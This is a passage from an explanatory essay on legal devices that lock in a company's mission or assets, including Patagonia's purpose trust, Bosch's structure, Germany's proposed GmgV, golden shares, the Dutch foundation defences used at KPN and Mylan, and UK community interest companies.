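Patagonia put a similar structure in place in 2022, sixty years after Bosch's executors began theirs and while its founder was still alive. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explained that he had considered two other options. He could have sold the company and given away the money, but a buyer might not have kept its values or its staff. He could also have listed it on the stock market, but he thought the pressure for short-term profit would have made that a disaster.

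Instead, the family transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the company, to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The non-voting stock, the other 98%, went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that fights environmental damage. Each year Patagonia pays the Collective the profits it does not reinvest or save for emergencies. The Collective is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may support political candidates as well as make grants.

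Patagonia was already a California benefit corporation with its values in its charter, but the charter protected those values only while the Chouinards or like-minded people held the votes. The trust now has to approve any change to the charter, including changes to the company's stated purpose and its promise to give 1% of sales to environmental groups. It also approves who sits on the board. The board oversees the executives, who run the business much as before.

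The trust does not seem to have any day-to-day role. It must approve certain decisions, but it leaves most of what makes Patagonia unusual, such as which materials it uses or how fast it grows, to directors it can replace.

### A trust without beneficiaries

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees misuse its property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, and for centuries English-speaking courts were reluctant to enforce one unless its purpose was charitable. American states now allow purpose trusts if somebody is responsible for enforcing them. Practitioners usually call this person a protector, though Oregon's statute uses the term trust enforcer. The protector monitors the trustees and can go to court if they ignore the purpose. The trust document can also give the protector other powers, such as dismissing trustees or approving amendments.

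If Patagonia's trustees voted to delete the environmental purpose from the company's charter, the protector could sue them, but customers and employees could not sue as beneficiaries. If the protector agreed with the trustees, it might be hard to find anyone else with the right to object. For charities, the state attorney general has that right. A draft amendment before the Oregon Legislative Assembly (2019) gives the attorney general a beneficiary's rights in charitable trusts, but gives those rights to the trust enforcer in the new business trusts.

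Most states base their law on section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. Its drafters apparently had modest purposes in mind, such as looking after a grave, according to testimony to the Oregon Legislative Assembly. Two of its rules suit companies badly. One limits how long anyone can enforce the trust. The suggested limit in the model text is 21 years, and Oregon's version allowed 90, according to Justia's *2017 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2017). The other lets a court decide that the trust has more property than its purpose requires and return the excess to the founder or the founder's heirs. That is sensible for a cemetery plot, but when the trust holds a controlling stake in a company, it gives disappointed heirs an argument for breaking the lock.

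Some states have dropped these limits and allow purpose trusts to last forever, but the Oregon State Bar (2025) notes that states which did only this did not create a framework for steward-owned businesses. Oregon tried to create one with the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2598* (2019), which introduced the "stewardship trust". Such a trust can own a stake in any kind of business and pursue a business purpose with "economic and noneconomic benefits". Under OregonLaws' *ORS 130.193 Stewardship trust*, the trust document can name one or more enforcers and set out how to replace them. If the position is vacant, a court must fill it, so the trust should always have an enforcer.

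Rules on amendment vary more than rules on duration or enforcement because they depend heavily on the individual trust document. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sometimes agree with its founder to change it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its founder has to decide in advance whether trustees, a protector or a court may change the terms. If the founder gives this power to the trustees alone, the lock is weak, even if the document calls the trust perpetual.

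Founders who need money can use a trust too. Several founders of Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, were ready to retire but could not afford to give their shares away. Newswise's *Can a business succeed without profit motives for individuals* describes how a trust bought their voting stock. The AI company Anthropic has a purpose trust that elects directors.

Groff and Gary classify Patagonia's trust as a noncharitable perpetual purpose trust. The public knows little else about its legal terms. Patagonia has not published the trust document, and its announcement left out who the protector is, what the protector may do, which state's law applies, and who can amend the terms. Patagonia calls the arrangement irrevocable, but an irrevocable trust can still be easy to amend. Bosch's charity, by contrast, has published its articles, which include the price of a share.

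### Did the Chouinards give up control?

Critics of the transfer said the family had kept control and avoided a large tax bill. Both points are largely correct. The family elects and oversees the trust's leadership, has seats on Patagonia's board, and guides the Holdfast Collective's philanthropic work. If the family had sold the company, it would have owed capital gains tax on most of the price. Its gift to the Collective avoided that tax, and American law exempts gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations from gift tax.

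In the family's defence, it can no longer sell Patagonia and keep the proceeds, and a gift to a 501(c)(4), unlike a gift to a charity, brings the donor no income tax deduction. The voting shares went to a trust that is not a charity, so that gift did not qualify for the gift tax exemption. The family would have been richer if it had sold the company and paid the tax. Whether the tax code should treat gifts to a 501(c)(4) so generously is a fair question, especially when the recipient can spend the money on politics, but it doesn't affect whether the lock works.

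The criticism about control matters more to the lock. The people who built the company are an obvious choice to pick the first stewards, but succession is harder. In the version of steward ownership that Sanders and Neitzel defend, nobody can inherit a steward's position. Patagonia has said that the family will elect the trust's leadership, but not what happens when the current members die or disagree. If the role passes to their children, the heirs will inherit control of the company even though they cannot inherit its value.

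Bosch's family is in a weaker position, with 7% of the votes and one of the ten partners. But the company's two bodies are less separate than the table suggests. When the company published its history, Christof Bosch was a partner in the Industrietreuhand and sat on both the supervisory board and the charity's board of trustees. His three seats probably help members of the three bodies understand each other, but he is far from a majority in any of them, whereas the same family guides both of Patagonia's owners.

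### The seven routes

Outside investors cannot start a conversion at either company because they have no votes. The remaining risk is that the people with votes will want to leave the mission themselves.

Those people can take four of the seven routes through ordinary shareholder resolutions: amending the constitution, changing the legal form, merging the company or issuing new shares. At Bosch the Industrietreuhand can pass all four, because its 93% of the votes exceeds the usual German threshold for each. At Patagonia they require the trust's vote, and the Holdfast Collective has no say unless state law gives one to every class of shares. New shares are a smaller danger than at Bellbird, because either company could issue non-voting shares without reducing the controlling body's percentage of the votes. Such an issue would reduce the charities' share of the company, and they could not prevent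 it.

Selling the business and leaving the company as an empty shell is easier to do in pieces. Bosch has about 500 subsidiaries and regional companies, and its executives can sell one without changing the parent company's articles. In October 2026 Bosch said it would move about 62,500 employees into new subsidiaries, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bosch ordnet Konzern neu* (2026) reported. This does not mean Bosch intends to sell those subsidiaries, and the employees' working conditions are supposed to stay the same, but a division is simpler to sell when it is a separate legal entity. The supervisory board could object to a sale, and the Industrietreuhand could replace its own representatives on the board. But each sale might look reasonable by itself, and together the sales might leave little of the company that the founder wanted to preserve. Patagonia's directors could likewise sell a brand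 or a product line, though the trust could remove the directors afterwards.

In both cases the money from such a sale would stay in the company or go to the non-profits as dividends. The people who approved the sale could not legally take the money for themselves, which removes the most common reason to propose one.

Dissolution would produce a similar result, and both firms do much better here than Novo Nordisk, where private investors would receive 72% of the remaining value. If Bosch paid its creditors and distributed the rest in proportion to capital held, about 99% would go to non-profits. If the Robert Bosch Stiftung then dissolved too, its assets would pass to another charity or a public body, and the tax office would have to approve the plan for using them. Patagonia would pay 98% to the Holdfast Collective. The remaining 2% belongs to the trust, and what would happen to it depends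 on the unpublished document.

The seventh route is to replace or persuade the lock-holder. At Bosch, a buyer would need the Industrietreuhand's votes and the charity's capital. Kögel and Berg point out that neither can realistically sell alone, because hardly anybody wants a stake without influence or will pay for influence without a return. A sale that ended the charity's majority would also need shareholders' approval. A bidder might well persuade the charity, which could spend the price on new hospitals and schools. It would then have to persuade the Industrietreuhand's ten partners, whose stated task is to preserve the company's financial independence and who would gain nothing personally by going against the will.

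That arrangement is strong, but it depends more on the partners' loyalty to the will than on a law that binds them to it. The executors to whom Robert Bosch addressed his instructions finished their work long ago, and no foundation authority supervises the Industrietreuhand, as the founder wished. If six of the ten partners came to believe that Bosch could survive only as part of a larger group, they could choose like-minded successors until hardly anyone was left to object. They could sincerely believe this after the weak results of 2025, when operating profit was only 2% of sales.

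At Patagonia, the mission itself could become a reason to sell. Chouinard rejected a sale because he doubted that a new owner would keep the company's values, but his stated aim was to put more money into fighting the environmental crisis. If a buyer offered several billion dollars for the whole company in 2045, the Holdfast Collective would receive 98% of the price and could protect more forest than any annual dividend would allow. The family members who guide the Collective also elect the leaders of the trust that has to approve the sale. They would earn nothing from it, and might sincerely conclude that selling Patagonia was the best way to save the planet. Only the protector could then stop them, and nobody outside knows who that is or how independent of the family.

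Separating votes from profits is therefore a good defence against greed, but a weaker one if the people with the votes change their minds about the mission. Bosch is better protected than Patagonia because the people who hold its votes are not responsible for spending the money.

### A German company form that nobody could unlock

Supporters of steward ownership in Germany want a lock that would hold even if people stopped wanting it. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum is the main lobby for the GmgV, a planned company form with permanently locked assets. Its *Einführung einer neuen Rechtsform, einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2024) describes the intended users as entrepreneurs who see themselves as trustees of a company and do not regard it as personal wealth.

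The existing alternatives are either too weak or too elaborate for most companies that want steward ownership. An ordinary GmbH is cheap to set up, but its shareholders can delete an asset lock from the articles whenever enough of them agree, unless they have given an outsider a veto. A foundation is more durable, but Kögel and Berg point out that assets given to a non-charitable foundation are subject to gift or inheritance tax of 30% to 50%, and that family foundations owe a further tax every thirty years. Reliefs for business property have reduced the first tax since 2009. A charitable foundation avoids these taxes but must normally spend its income within two years, while a business often has to save for longer. Bosch combined a charity with a partnership, but this took the executors more than two decades and would be hard for a software firm with twenty employees to copy.

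Academics published a first draft of the new form in 2020, according to Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)*. The previous coalition government adopted the idea but never carried it out (PwC Deutschland, *Update zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026). It was number 37 of 41 points in that government's last growth plan (Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, 2026). The present coalition included it in its 2025 agreement, and the justice and finance ministries published their framework in February 2026.

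Under the framework from Germany's justice and finance ministries, each member would normally have one vote regardless of how much they had invested, though founders could have extra votes or vetoes. Managers would get no profit-related bonus, as in the 2024 draft. Each company would have to belong to one of the auditing associations that already inspect Germany's cooperatives, which would check every year or two whether it had kept its assets locked. These audits would fill the gap in supervision that Robert Bosch deliberately left. A GmgV could move to another EU country only by adopting a legal form with a comparable asset lock.

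Stiftung Marktwirtschaft calls the plan false labelling and a vehicle for tax avoidance. The ministries intend to give the form no tax advantages and to charge a periodic substitute for inheritance tax, because assets that never pass to heirs would otherwise escape it. In *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, which campaigns against tax avoidance, supports a design that taxes transfers according to their value, so the argument over tax is now about the details. The auditors' institute, IDW (2026), approves of the aims but does not consider a new legal form essential. The notaries' association, Deutscher Notarverein, welcomes the new form in its *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). Its members would gain work if founders had to have their articles notarised, as the ministries are considering.

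The objection of rigidity also persists. Thorsten Luber, who advises on company succession, raised it again in a November 2026 press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge*, when the government was still only planning the new legal form.

The lock would protect a company's money better than its mission, and it would suit some missions better than others. The framework bars a GmgV from paying out profits to its members or to third parties. On a plain reading, third parties include non-profits, so a German Patagonia that adopted the form would have to stop paying its yearly dividend to the Holdfast Collective.

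## Veto rights held by an outsider: golden shares and Dutch foundations

Robert Bosch's executors took more than two decades to separate voting rights from profits, and the Chouinards had to give their company away. A golden share, or veto share, is a less demanding arrangement. The company issues one extra share, worth almost nothing, to an outsider who can veto a short list of decisions. The owners still run the business and may even keep its profits, but they need the outsider's consent to convert or sell it.

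### Writing the veto

Bellbird's founder could have used a golden share instead of giving 400 ordinary shares to a foundation. The charter would create a new class, Class V, with a single share. That share would pay no dividend, return its face value of one cent on a winding up, and carry no vote for directors. The foundation would hold it, and Bellbird would need the foundation's written consent to:

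- amend the charter, whether directly or by merger, conversion or otherwise;
- change its legal form or move to another state or country;
- merge with another company;
- sell all or substantially all of its assets;
- issue more Class V shares;
- dissolve.

This veto survives dilution because it does not depend on a percentage of shares. The ban on issuing more Class V shares matters because a class normally decides by majority. Without the ban, the board could issue two Class V shares to allies, who could then outvote the foundation and give the class's consent to anything.

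Without the veto over charter amendments, the other shareholders might delete Class V and then convert the company. Delaware law gives a class its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, but the preferred shareholders in the 1989 and 1992 disputes found that a merger could get round a class vote. The wording on mergers and conversions closes that gap. OpenAI's Class N share and Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares also put special rights into separate classes.

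### What the list leaves out

Bellbird's other shareholders now can't take any of the six steps, but they may not need to. Suppose the company's most valuable asset is a cheap chip that separates speech from background noise. The board grants a maker of expensive hearing aids an exclusive worldwide licence to the design for the life of the patents, in return for one large payment. Bellbird still owns the patents and its charter is unchanged, but it can no longer use its best technology. The foundation could argue in court that the licence amounts to a sale of substantially all the assets, and it might win, but it would first have to prove how much of Bellbird's value lay in the chip. If the list had included licences, the foundation could have vetoed the deal.

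The board could also avoid the veto by selling through a subsidiary. Bellbird could move its factory and patents into a new wholly owned company, Bellbird Devices, which would look routine. Bellbird Devices could then sell everything to a competitor. The list restricts only Bellbird's own actions, so it would not cover that sale. Delaware's rule on shareholder approval of asset sales counts a wholly owned subsidiary's property as the parent's, but only for the purposes of that rule. Because the foundation's veto comes from the charter, the charter needs its own wording to cover subsidiaries, such as "Bellbird or any company it controls".

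A careful lawyer would add licences, leases, pledges and the acts of subsidiaries to the list of decisions subject to veto. The list would then also cover ordinary business, since a hearing-aid company may license software every month. The parties would probably agree on a threshold of, say, $1 million, but the board could then avoid the veto by signing five licences for $900,000 each.

No list of this kind covers gradual change. Bellbird's managers could keep the cheap model in the catalogue but stop improving it, and spend the research budget on luxury earpieces. They wouldn't need anyone's consent, and the foundation couldn't replace them because it has no votes.

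### A steward with one per cent

In the golden-share model that the Purpose Foundation promotes, the people who run the company have 99% of the votes and no economic rights. An independent non-profit has the other 1%. The articles contain the principles of steward ownership, and the non-profit can veto any change to the articles and any action that affects those principles. Its 1% of the votes is too few to block a resolution, so the protection comes entirely from the veto. The Finnish software company Sharetribe and the German company Wildplastic both use the model.

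The best-known example is Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on fighting deforestation. Its owners considered making it a non-profit or setting up a foundation, but thought neither offered the right mix of flexibility and security, so they adopted a golden share in 2018. According to the Purpose Foundation, nobody inside or outside Ecosia has economic rights to it, and the company "will never be sold".

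That promise sounds stronger than the veto share itself. In *Stewardship Ownership Foundation*, the Dutch tax lawyer Ineke Koele calls the veto share a "light model" and classes it as a mission lock without an asset lock. She classes Bosch and Patagonia as having an asset lock. I think her classification is compatible with the Purpose Foundation's description only if the ban on taking money out of Ecosia is a clause in the company's articles that the veto protects.

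 If the non-profit consented, the stewards could delete that clause. At Bosch the money already belongs to a charity, whatever anybody consents to.

Much therefore depends on who holds the veto. The Purpose Foundation holds veto shares in several companies. It understands the principles, would earn nothing if any of these companies were sold, and would be embarrassed if a famous one left steward ownership with its consent. But it also promotes the model, and its sister firms invest in such companies. If a struggling company asked it to relax the rules to attract an investor, it might prefer a quiet compromise to a public failure. A German supervisor, like Denmark's regulator, would find it hard to object to a lawful decision.

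Thomas (2023), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, describes an American version in which a Delaware public benefit corporation gives all the votes to its managers, all the economic rights to its investors, and a veto over critical decisions to an independent foundation. Thomas argues that social enterprises stay small because managers and investors do not trust each other to pursue both profit and purpose. Under this model, neither group can change the arrangement alone, and the foundation can veto a change that both want.

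### Governments as veto holders

Governments have mostly used golden shares to keep some control over companies they privatise. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales (Holland & Knight, 2025). Such shares were rare in the United States before June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. President Trump allowed the purchase under a national security agreement that gave the government a golden share.

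U.S. Steel issued the U.S. government a single share of Class G preferred stock. The government cannot sell or transfer the share and receives no economic benefit from it, according to press reports summarised by the law firm Cravath. The share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. U.S. Steel also needs the government's consent to reduce its committed capital investment. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With "Golden Share"* also lists moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, closing plants and transferring jobs abroad as acts that need consent. An outsider can check whether most of these acts have happened more easily than whether a company still serves a social purpose. The security agreement is secret, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, but the share's rights are in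 U.S. Steel's charter.

PublicSource found from the company's filings that Trump or his designee holds the golden share's powers while he is president, and that the Treasury and Commerce departments hold them under anyone else. This contradicts Trump's statement that future presidents would inherit the same authority. In a letter of 20 November 2025, Trump wrote that he held the share and named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers. An election can therefore change who decides and what they want. A government could also consent to one plant closure in exchange for a new factory elsewhere. Voters may welcome that flexibility, but it would not suit a founder who wanted to protect a fixed purpose.

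The European Court of Justice has restricted governments' golden shares because they can discourage investors from other member states. In June 2002 it ruled against France's power to approve large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, since investors could not tell when the minister might refuse. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because ministers could oppose only certain decisions, within fixed time limits and on energy-policy grounds that a court could review. Britain argued that its veto at the airport operator BAA was a matter of ordinary company law, but lost in 2003. These rulings concern governments and do not prevent a private founder from giving a veto to a foundation.

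In September 2006 the court also ruled against the Dutch State's special shares in the postal company TPG and the telecoms company KPN. The State had taken its KPN share at privatisation in 1994 so that decisions fundamentally changing the company's structure would need its approval. KPN removed the share from its articles in 2006, according to the Foundation Preference Shares B KPN. That foundation also dates from the privatisation, and it kept its own power over KPN after the State lost its power.

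### Three uses of a stichting

A stichting is a Dutch foundation. Its board members often choose their own successors, and they can amend its articles, merge it or dissolve it. Dutch companies use such foundations to hold voting rights in three ways.

In the simplest arrangement, a stichting (a Dutch foundation) owns all of a company's shares and issues depositary receipts to investors. Each receipt entitles its owner to the dividends and sale proceeds of one share, while the foundation keeps the vote. If Bellbird were Dutch, its founder and investors could exchange their 1,000 shares for 1,000 receipts. A competitor could buy every receipt and still not elect a director. Triodos Bank, a Dutch lender to social and environmental projects, raised capital through such receipts for decades.

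This arrangement separates votes from profits but does not create an asset lock, because investors keep the residual claim. Its strength depends on who appoints the foundation's board and whether investors can exchange their receipts for voting shares. In listed companies, Dutch law lets receipt holders ask the foundation for authority to vote, though the foundation can refuse in some circumstances, including a hostile bid.

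A stichting can instead hold priority shares, a few shares with special rights over appointments or amendments. The paint maker AkzoNobel has had them since 1926. Its foundation owns 48 priority shares, which carried 38,400 votes in July 2026, about 0.02% of the total, against 171 million for the ordinary shares, according to AkzoNobel's *Extraordinary General Meeting of shareholders 2026* (2026). The foundation's power comes mainly from two other rights, which AkzoNobel's *How does the Stichting Akzo Nobel work?* (2017) explains. It can make binding nominations to both of the company's boards, and any amendment to the articles needs its approval. Shareholders cannot set aside a binding nomination because the right dates from a time when Dutch law allowed it to be absolute. The foundation intends to use its nomination right only in exceptional circumstances, such as a bid the company has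 not agreed to.

The third use is an option on preference shares. The foundation normally owns no shares, but in an emergency it can buy enough new ones to outvote a bidder.

### How the option outvotes a bidder

Suppose Bellbird, a listed Dutch company, has 1,000 ordinary shares, each with one vote, a face value of €0.04 and a market price of €50. A bidder buys 600 of them for €30,000 and expects to replace the board. But the company has already given a friendly foundation the right to buy up to 999 preference shares, one fewer than the number of existing shares.

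The foundation exercises the option and receives 999 preference shares, also with one vote each. Dutch law requires it to pay only a quarter of their face value, or one cent a share, so it pays €9.99. The bidder's 600 shares now carry 30% of the 1,999 votes, down from 60%, and the foundation has just under 50%. The foundation needs only one more vote for a simple majority, so the bidder could outvote it only with the votes of all 1,000 ordinary shares.

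The bidder still owns 60% of the ordinary shares and receives their dividends. The foundation receives a small fixed dividend, enough to pay the interest on the bank loan it used to buy its shares. An American "poison pill" threatens to make a bidder's stake less valuable, while the Dutch version takes away the bidder's voting control (Chazen and Werdmuller, 2015, *The Dutch Poison Pill*). A foundation rarely has to use it, because few bidders will pay for a voting majority they could lose the next day. Chazen and Werdmuller knew of only four cases in fifteen years.

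### KPN against América Móvil, 2013

América Móvil, the Mexican telecoms group controlled by Carlos Slim, announced on 9 August 2013 that it intended to bid for all of KPN. It offered €2.40 a share, or €7.2 billion for the shares it did not already own. It held just under 30%, according to Telecompaper's *KPN foundation blocks America Movil bid* (2013).

The foundation exercised its option on 29 August and received 4,258,098,272 preference shares, which carried almost half of all the votes. América Móvil's share of the votes fell to just under 15%. Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN* gives the face value as €0.04 per share. The foundation paid a quarter of that, or about €42.6 million in total. This was about 0.4% of the value of KPN's ordinary shares, which were worth about €10.2 billion at the bid price.

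In its announcement, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013) complained that América Móvil had not first tried to agree a merger protocol with KPN. The bid had left employees, customers and the Dutch government uncertain about jobs, strategy and vital infrastructure. The foundation said it would hold the shares only temporarily. Chazen and Werdmuller report that some lawyers found the foundation's argument questionable, because Dutch law lets a bidder go directly to shareholders. They saw the move as a way to strengthen KPN's board in negotiations over governance and price.

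América Móvil dropped its bid for KPN in October. According to DutchNews' *América Móvil drops efforts to take over KPN* (2013), the company said the foundation had blocked it from acquiring more than half the votes, at the expense of shareholders who wanted to sell. But KPN had also refused to continue talks without a higher price, and Telecompaper's *America Movil abandons KPN takeover bid* gives both reasons for the failure. The option clearly prevented América Móvil from taking control without an agreement, but it is harder to say whether KPN would have stayed independent if the offer had been higher.

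On 10 November the foundation asked KPN to cancel the shares. Shareholders agreed on 10 January 2014, and the cancellation took effect on 21 March (KPN, 2014). That day the foundation's option became available again, this time over 4.27 billion shares, according to the financial regulator's register (AFM, *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN*).

### Mylan against Teva, 2015

Mylan, an American maker of generic drugs, became a Dutch company in early 2015 through a merger. On 3 April it gave a new foundation an option to buy preference shares. Its Israeli competitor Teva proposed a takeover on 21 April. The foundation exercised the option on 23 July and received 488,388,431 shares for about $1.3 million, according to Mylan's *Schedule 14A*. Mylan had about 492 million ordinary shares outstanding, so the foundation now held 49.8% of the votes in a company worth more than $20 billion.

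The foundation said it wanted "a level playing field" in a coming vote on Mylan's plan to buy another drug maker, Perrigo. Observers expected it to cast just enough votes to cancel out Teva's 4.6% stake. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mylan Uses Dutch Foundation to Thwart Teva's Takeover Bid*, Teva replied that the foundation had relied on false assumptions and might deprive Mylan's shareholders of a valuable deal.

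Four days after the foundation exercised its option, Teva withdrew its proposal because it had agreed to buy Allergan's generics business instead. Teva must have been negotiating that purchase before the foundation acted, so the Mylan case is weaker evidence of the option's power than the KPN case. On 19 September the foundation asked Mylan to cancel the shares it had acquired, but it kept the right to use the option again if a new threat appeared. Mylan's shareholders approved the Perrigo purchase, but too few of Perrigo's shareholders accepted the offer for the purchase to go through.

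### How long the protection may last

Dutch law treats this defence as temporary. In a 2003 case about the property company Rodamco North America, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a protective measure must be proportionate and that keeping one in place indefinitely is generally not justified. Takeover law sets a firmer limit. Anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a listed Dutch company must normally bid for the remaining shares. An independent protective foundation responding to a public bid is exempt, but for no more than two years.

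The KPN foundation's contract also sets a two-year period, after which the foundation may require KPN to propose cancelling the shares. It may do so earlier if its bank wants the loan repaid. In practice, it held the shares for less than seven months. The foundation, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, says in its *Policy of the Foundation* that it should normally vote the shares only for a limited period, because management should not ignore a change in the balance of power among shareholders for long. Since 2021, the board of a listed Dutch company has also been able to invoke a reflection period of up to 250 days without a foundation.

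The option can last much longer than the shares. Shareholders can authorise the board to issue shares for up to five years at a time, but an option granted within that period can still be exercised after it ends. In April 2006 KPN's shareholders refused to renew the board's authority to issue preference shares. The foundation kept its right to demand such shares, even though KPN lost the right to place them with the foundation.

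Courts have paid close attention to the wording of these option contracts. In 2007, two activist shareholders of the industrial company Stork wanted to replace its supervisory board so that the company would sell some businesses. Stork's foundation exercised its option, but the contract covered only hostile bidders and corporate raiders, so an Amsterdam court ordered the foundation's new shares cancelled. Companies have since written broader contracts. In a 2010 case about ASMI, which makes chip-production equipment, the Supreme Court held that the lower court could not review the foundation's exercise of its option in that type of proceeding. As of 2015, no court had decided whether a foundation could block a bid that most shareholders supported.

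A two-year limit is reasonable for a takeover, which is usually over within months, but it works poorly as a mission lock because a bidder or a determined group of shareholders can wait for it to expire.

### When the board proposes the conversion

The company usually sets up the foundation and arranges the appointment of its first board. Chazen and Werdmuller observe that the defence works only if the foundation's board shares the concerns of the company's board. Such a foundation helps against an outsider but gives little protection if the company's own board wants to abandon the mission.

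Five years after Mylan resisted Teva, citing its independence, its board proposed combining the company with Upjohn, a division of Pfizer. Mylan (2020) reported that 99.6% of the votes cast were in favour, so a foundation with nearly half the votes cannot have voted against the deal. The foundation's option could block Teva, but it made no visible difference once the board supported a merger. The merger may well have been good for Mylan, which had no special social mission to abandon.

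AkzoNobel made a similar choice in 2026. In May it rejected a €12.5 billion cash offer from Nippon Paint and Sherwin-Williams that would have broken up the business, and kept its plan to merge with the American company Axalta (Bloomberg, *Akzo Nobel Rejects €12.5 Billion Offer From Nippon Paint*, 2026). In August, 98.87% of votes cast supported the merger and 98.72% the new articles of association (AkzoNobel, *Voting results EGM 2026*, 2026). Under the terms published in 2017, the foundation that holds the priority shares would also have to approve those articles. But in 2017 the foundation's board consisted of four members of AkzoNobel's supervisory board. If that is still true, the directors who supported the merger also decided whether the foundation should object.

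An outside regulator has been a more serious obstacle to the merger of AkzoNobel and Axalta. In November 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that the merger might substantially reduce competition and said it would begin an in-depth investigation unless the companies offered acceptable remedies (*AkzoNobel / Axalta merger inquiry*, 2026).

KPN's foundation, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, is more independent. In 2013 none of its five board members had ties to KPN, and its contract, the *Option Agreement Preference Shares B*, requires it to vote "completely independently". But the contract also lets either party end the arrangement with three months' notice before the foundation exercises the option. Chazen and Werdmuller write that a company typically cannot revoke such an option alone, so KPN's 1994 terms seem unusually weak. A board that planned to sell KPN could cancel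 the option first. The foundation could still exercise it during the notice period, but only if it recognised the plan in time. It would also have to oppose a sale that KPN had negotiated, even though its main complaint about América Móvil was the lack of negotiation.

The table compares the devices on all seven routes, assuming a well-drafted list for the golden share and AkzoNobel's 2017 terms for the priority shares.

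| Route | Golden share | Priority shares | Option on preference shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Holder can refuse | Foundation can refuse | Foundation can buy shares and vote against |
| Change the legal form | Holder can refuse | Foundation can refuse if the articles change | Foundation can buy shares and vote against |
| Merge | Holder can refuse | Foundation can refuse if the articles change | Foundation can buy shares and vote against |
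| Sell the business | Holder can refuse if the list covers licences and subsidiaries | No veto, only influence over new directors | Foundation can vote against if shareholders have a vote |
| Issue new shares | Veto stays the same | Special rights stay the same | Option grows with the share capital |
| Dissolve | Holder can refuse | No specific veto | Foundation can buy shares and vote against |
| Replace or persuade the lock-holder | Depends on the holder's own rules | Easy if the company's directors run the foundation | Foundation can decline to act, or the company may be able to end the contract |

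### Refusing and acting

The holder of a golden share can protect the mission by doing nothing. If Bellbird asks for consent to a merger and the foundation's directors cannot agree, the merger does not go ahead. A foundation that has only an option to buy shares must notice the threat, borrow money, buy the shares, vote them and perhaps defend all of this in court, so the conversion succeeds if its directors hesitate.

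Small changes in drafting can remove the golden share's advantage. Belgium's ministers had a limited time to object to decisions at the gas companies, and a company might reasonably ask a private veto holder to accept a deadline too. If thirty days of silence from the foundation counted as consent, Bellbird's board could send its request in August, when the foundation's directors may be away. The board might also act without asking. A registrar or notary may stop an improper charter amendment, but nobody checks a licence before the parties sign it. The foundation would then have to sue, and the licensee might argue that it didn't know about the veto.

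Some holders can do more than veto decisions, which helps against gradual change. AkzoNobel's priority shares include a power over appointments that Bellbird's foundation lacks, and U.S. Steel's golden share includes one board seat. Bellbird's founder could give the foundation a similar right, along with rights to see the accounts and to be told about large contracts before the board signs them. The foundation would then need people who understood the business well enough to use those rights.

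The founder would also have to decide what happens if the foundation closes or runs out of money. If the Class V share passed to the foundation's creditors, they could sell their consent to the highest bidder. If it lapsed, the other shareholders could convert Bellbird immediately. The charter could name a second foundation to take over the share, but that foundation would have to be willing to accept it, perhaps forty years later.

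## Assets that cannot be paid out: the UK community interest company

A golden share protects a company only while its holder is willing to veto a conversion. An asset lock gives people much less reason to convert the company, because they cannot take its wealth with them. Britain's community interest company (CIC) has an asset lock set by statute, so its owners cannot vote to remove it.

### The building society windfalls

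A building society is a mutual lender owned by its savers and borrowers, with no outside shareholders. Unspent profit builds up as reserves, which no single member can withdraw. A 1986 Act allowed members to vote to turn their society into an ordinary company, and Abbey National's members did so in 1989. The biggest wave of conversions came in 1997, when Halifax, Alliance & Leicester, Woolwich and Northern Rock listed on the stock market. Halifax alone gave free shares to more than seven million people.

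Suppose a society has 100,000 members and £200 million of reserves, most of which it earned before the present members joined. As a mutual, it can use the reserves to offer better interest rates, worth perhaps £50 a year to each member. If it converts and divides shares worth £200 million equally, each member gets £2,000, equal to forty years of better rates. A member who expects to stay for ten years is therefore choosing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who opened an account last spring gets the same £2,000 as someone who joined thirty years ago, and people who would have joined later get nothing.

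Members who voted for conversion broke no promise, because they owned the society and the law let them divide it. But the prospect of a windfall also attracted "carpetbaggers", who opened accounts at one society after another. In late 1997 Nationwide began requiring new members to sign over any future windfall to charity. Existing members kept their right to a windfall, and a motion to convert the society narrowly failed in 1998.

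Under an asset lock, the £200 million would have had to go to another mutual or a charity. The member would then have been choosing between £500 and nothing. Twenty years after Abbey National's conversion, none of the converted societies was still an independent bank, and Northern Rock had collapsed. Staying mutual did not guarantee prudence, however, as the failure of the Dunfermline Building Society in 2009 showed.

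### Who can be a CIC

Parliament created the CIC in 2004. According to the official notes to the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* (2004), CICs were meant for businesses in fields such as childcare, social housing and community transport that wanted the relative freedom of a company and an assurance that they would not distribute their profits. A CIC cannot be a charity and gets none of a charity's tax reliefs. Anderson (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, said there were over 42,000 CICs. They range from multi-million-pound health services to Market Harborough Fixers, whose volunteers teach people to mend toasters and clothes.

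A CIC must meet the community interest test when it registers and for as long as it exists. It does so if a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community or a section of it. The word "might" makes the test easy to meet, and the drafters intended it to be wider and simpler than the one for charities. The regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* (2025) gives "regular drinkers of ABC beer" as an example of a group that would probably not count as a community. Political campaigning does not count as a benefit.

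A manufacturer can pass the community interest test by devoting the profits from its sales to a good cause, even if the product itself helps no one (Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, *Information Pack*, 2024).

### What a CIC may pay out

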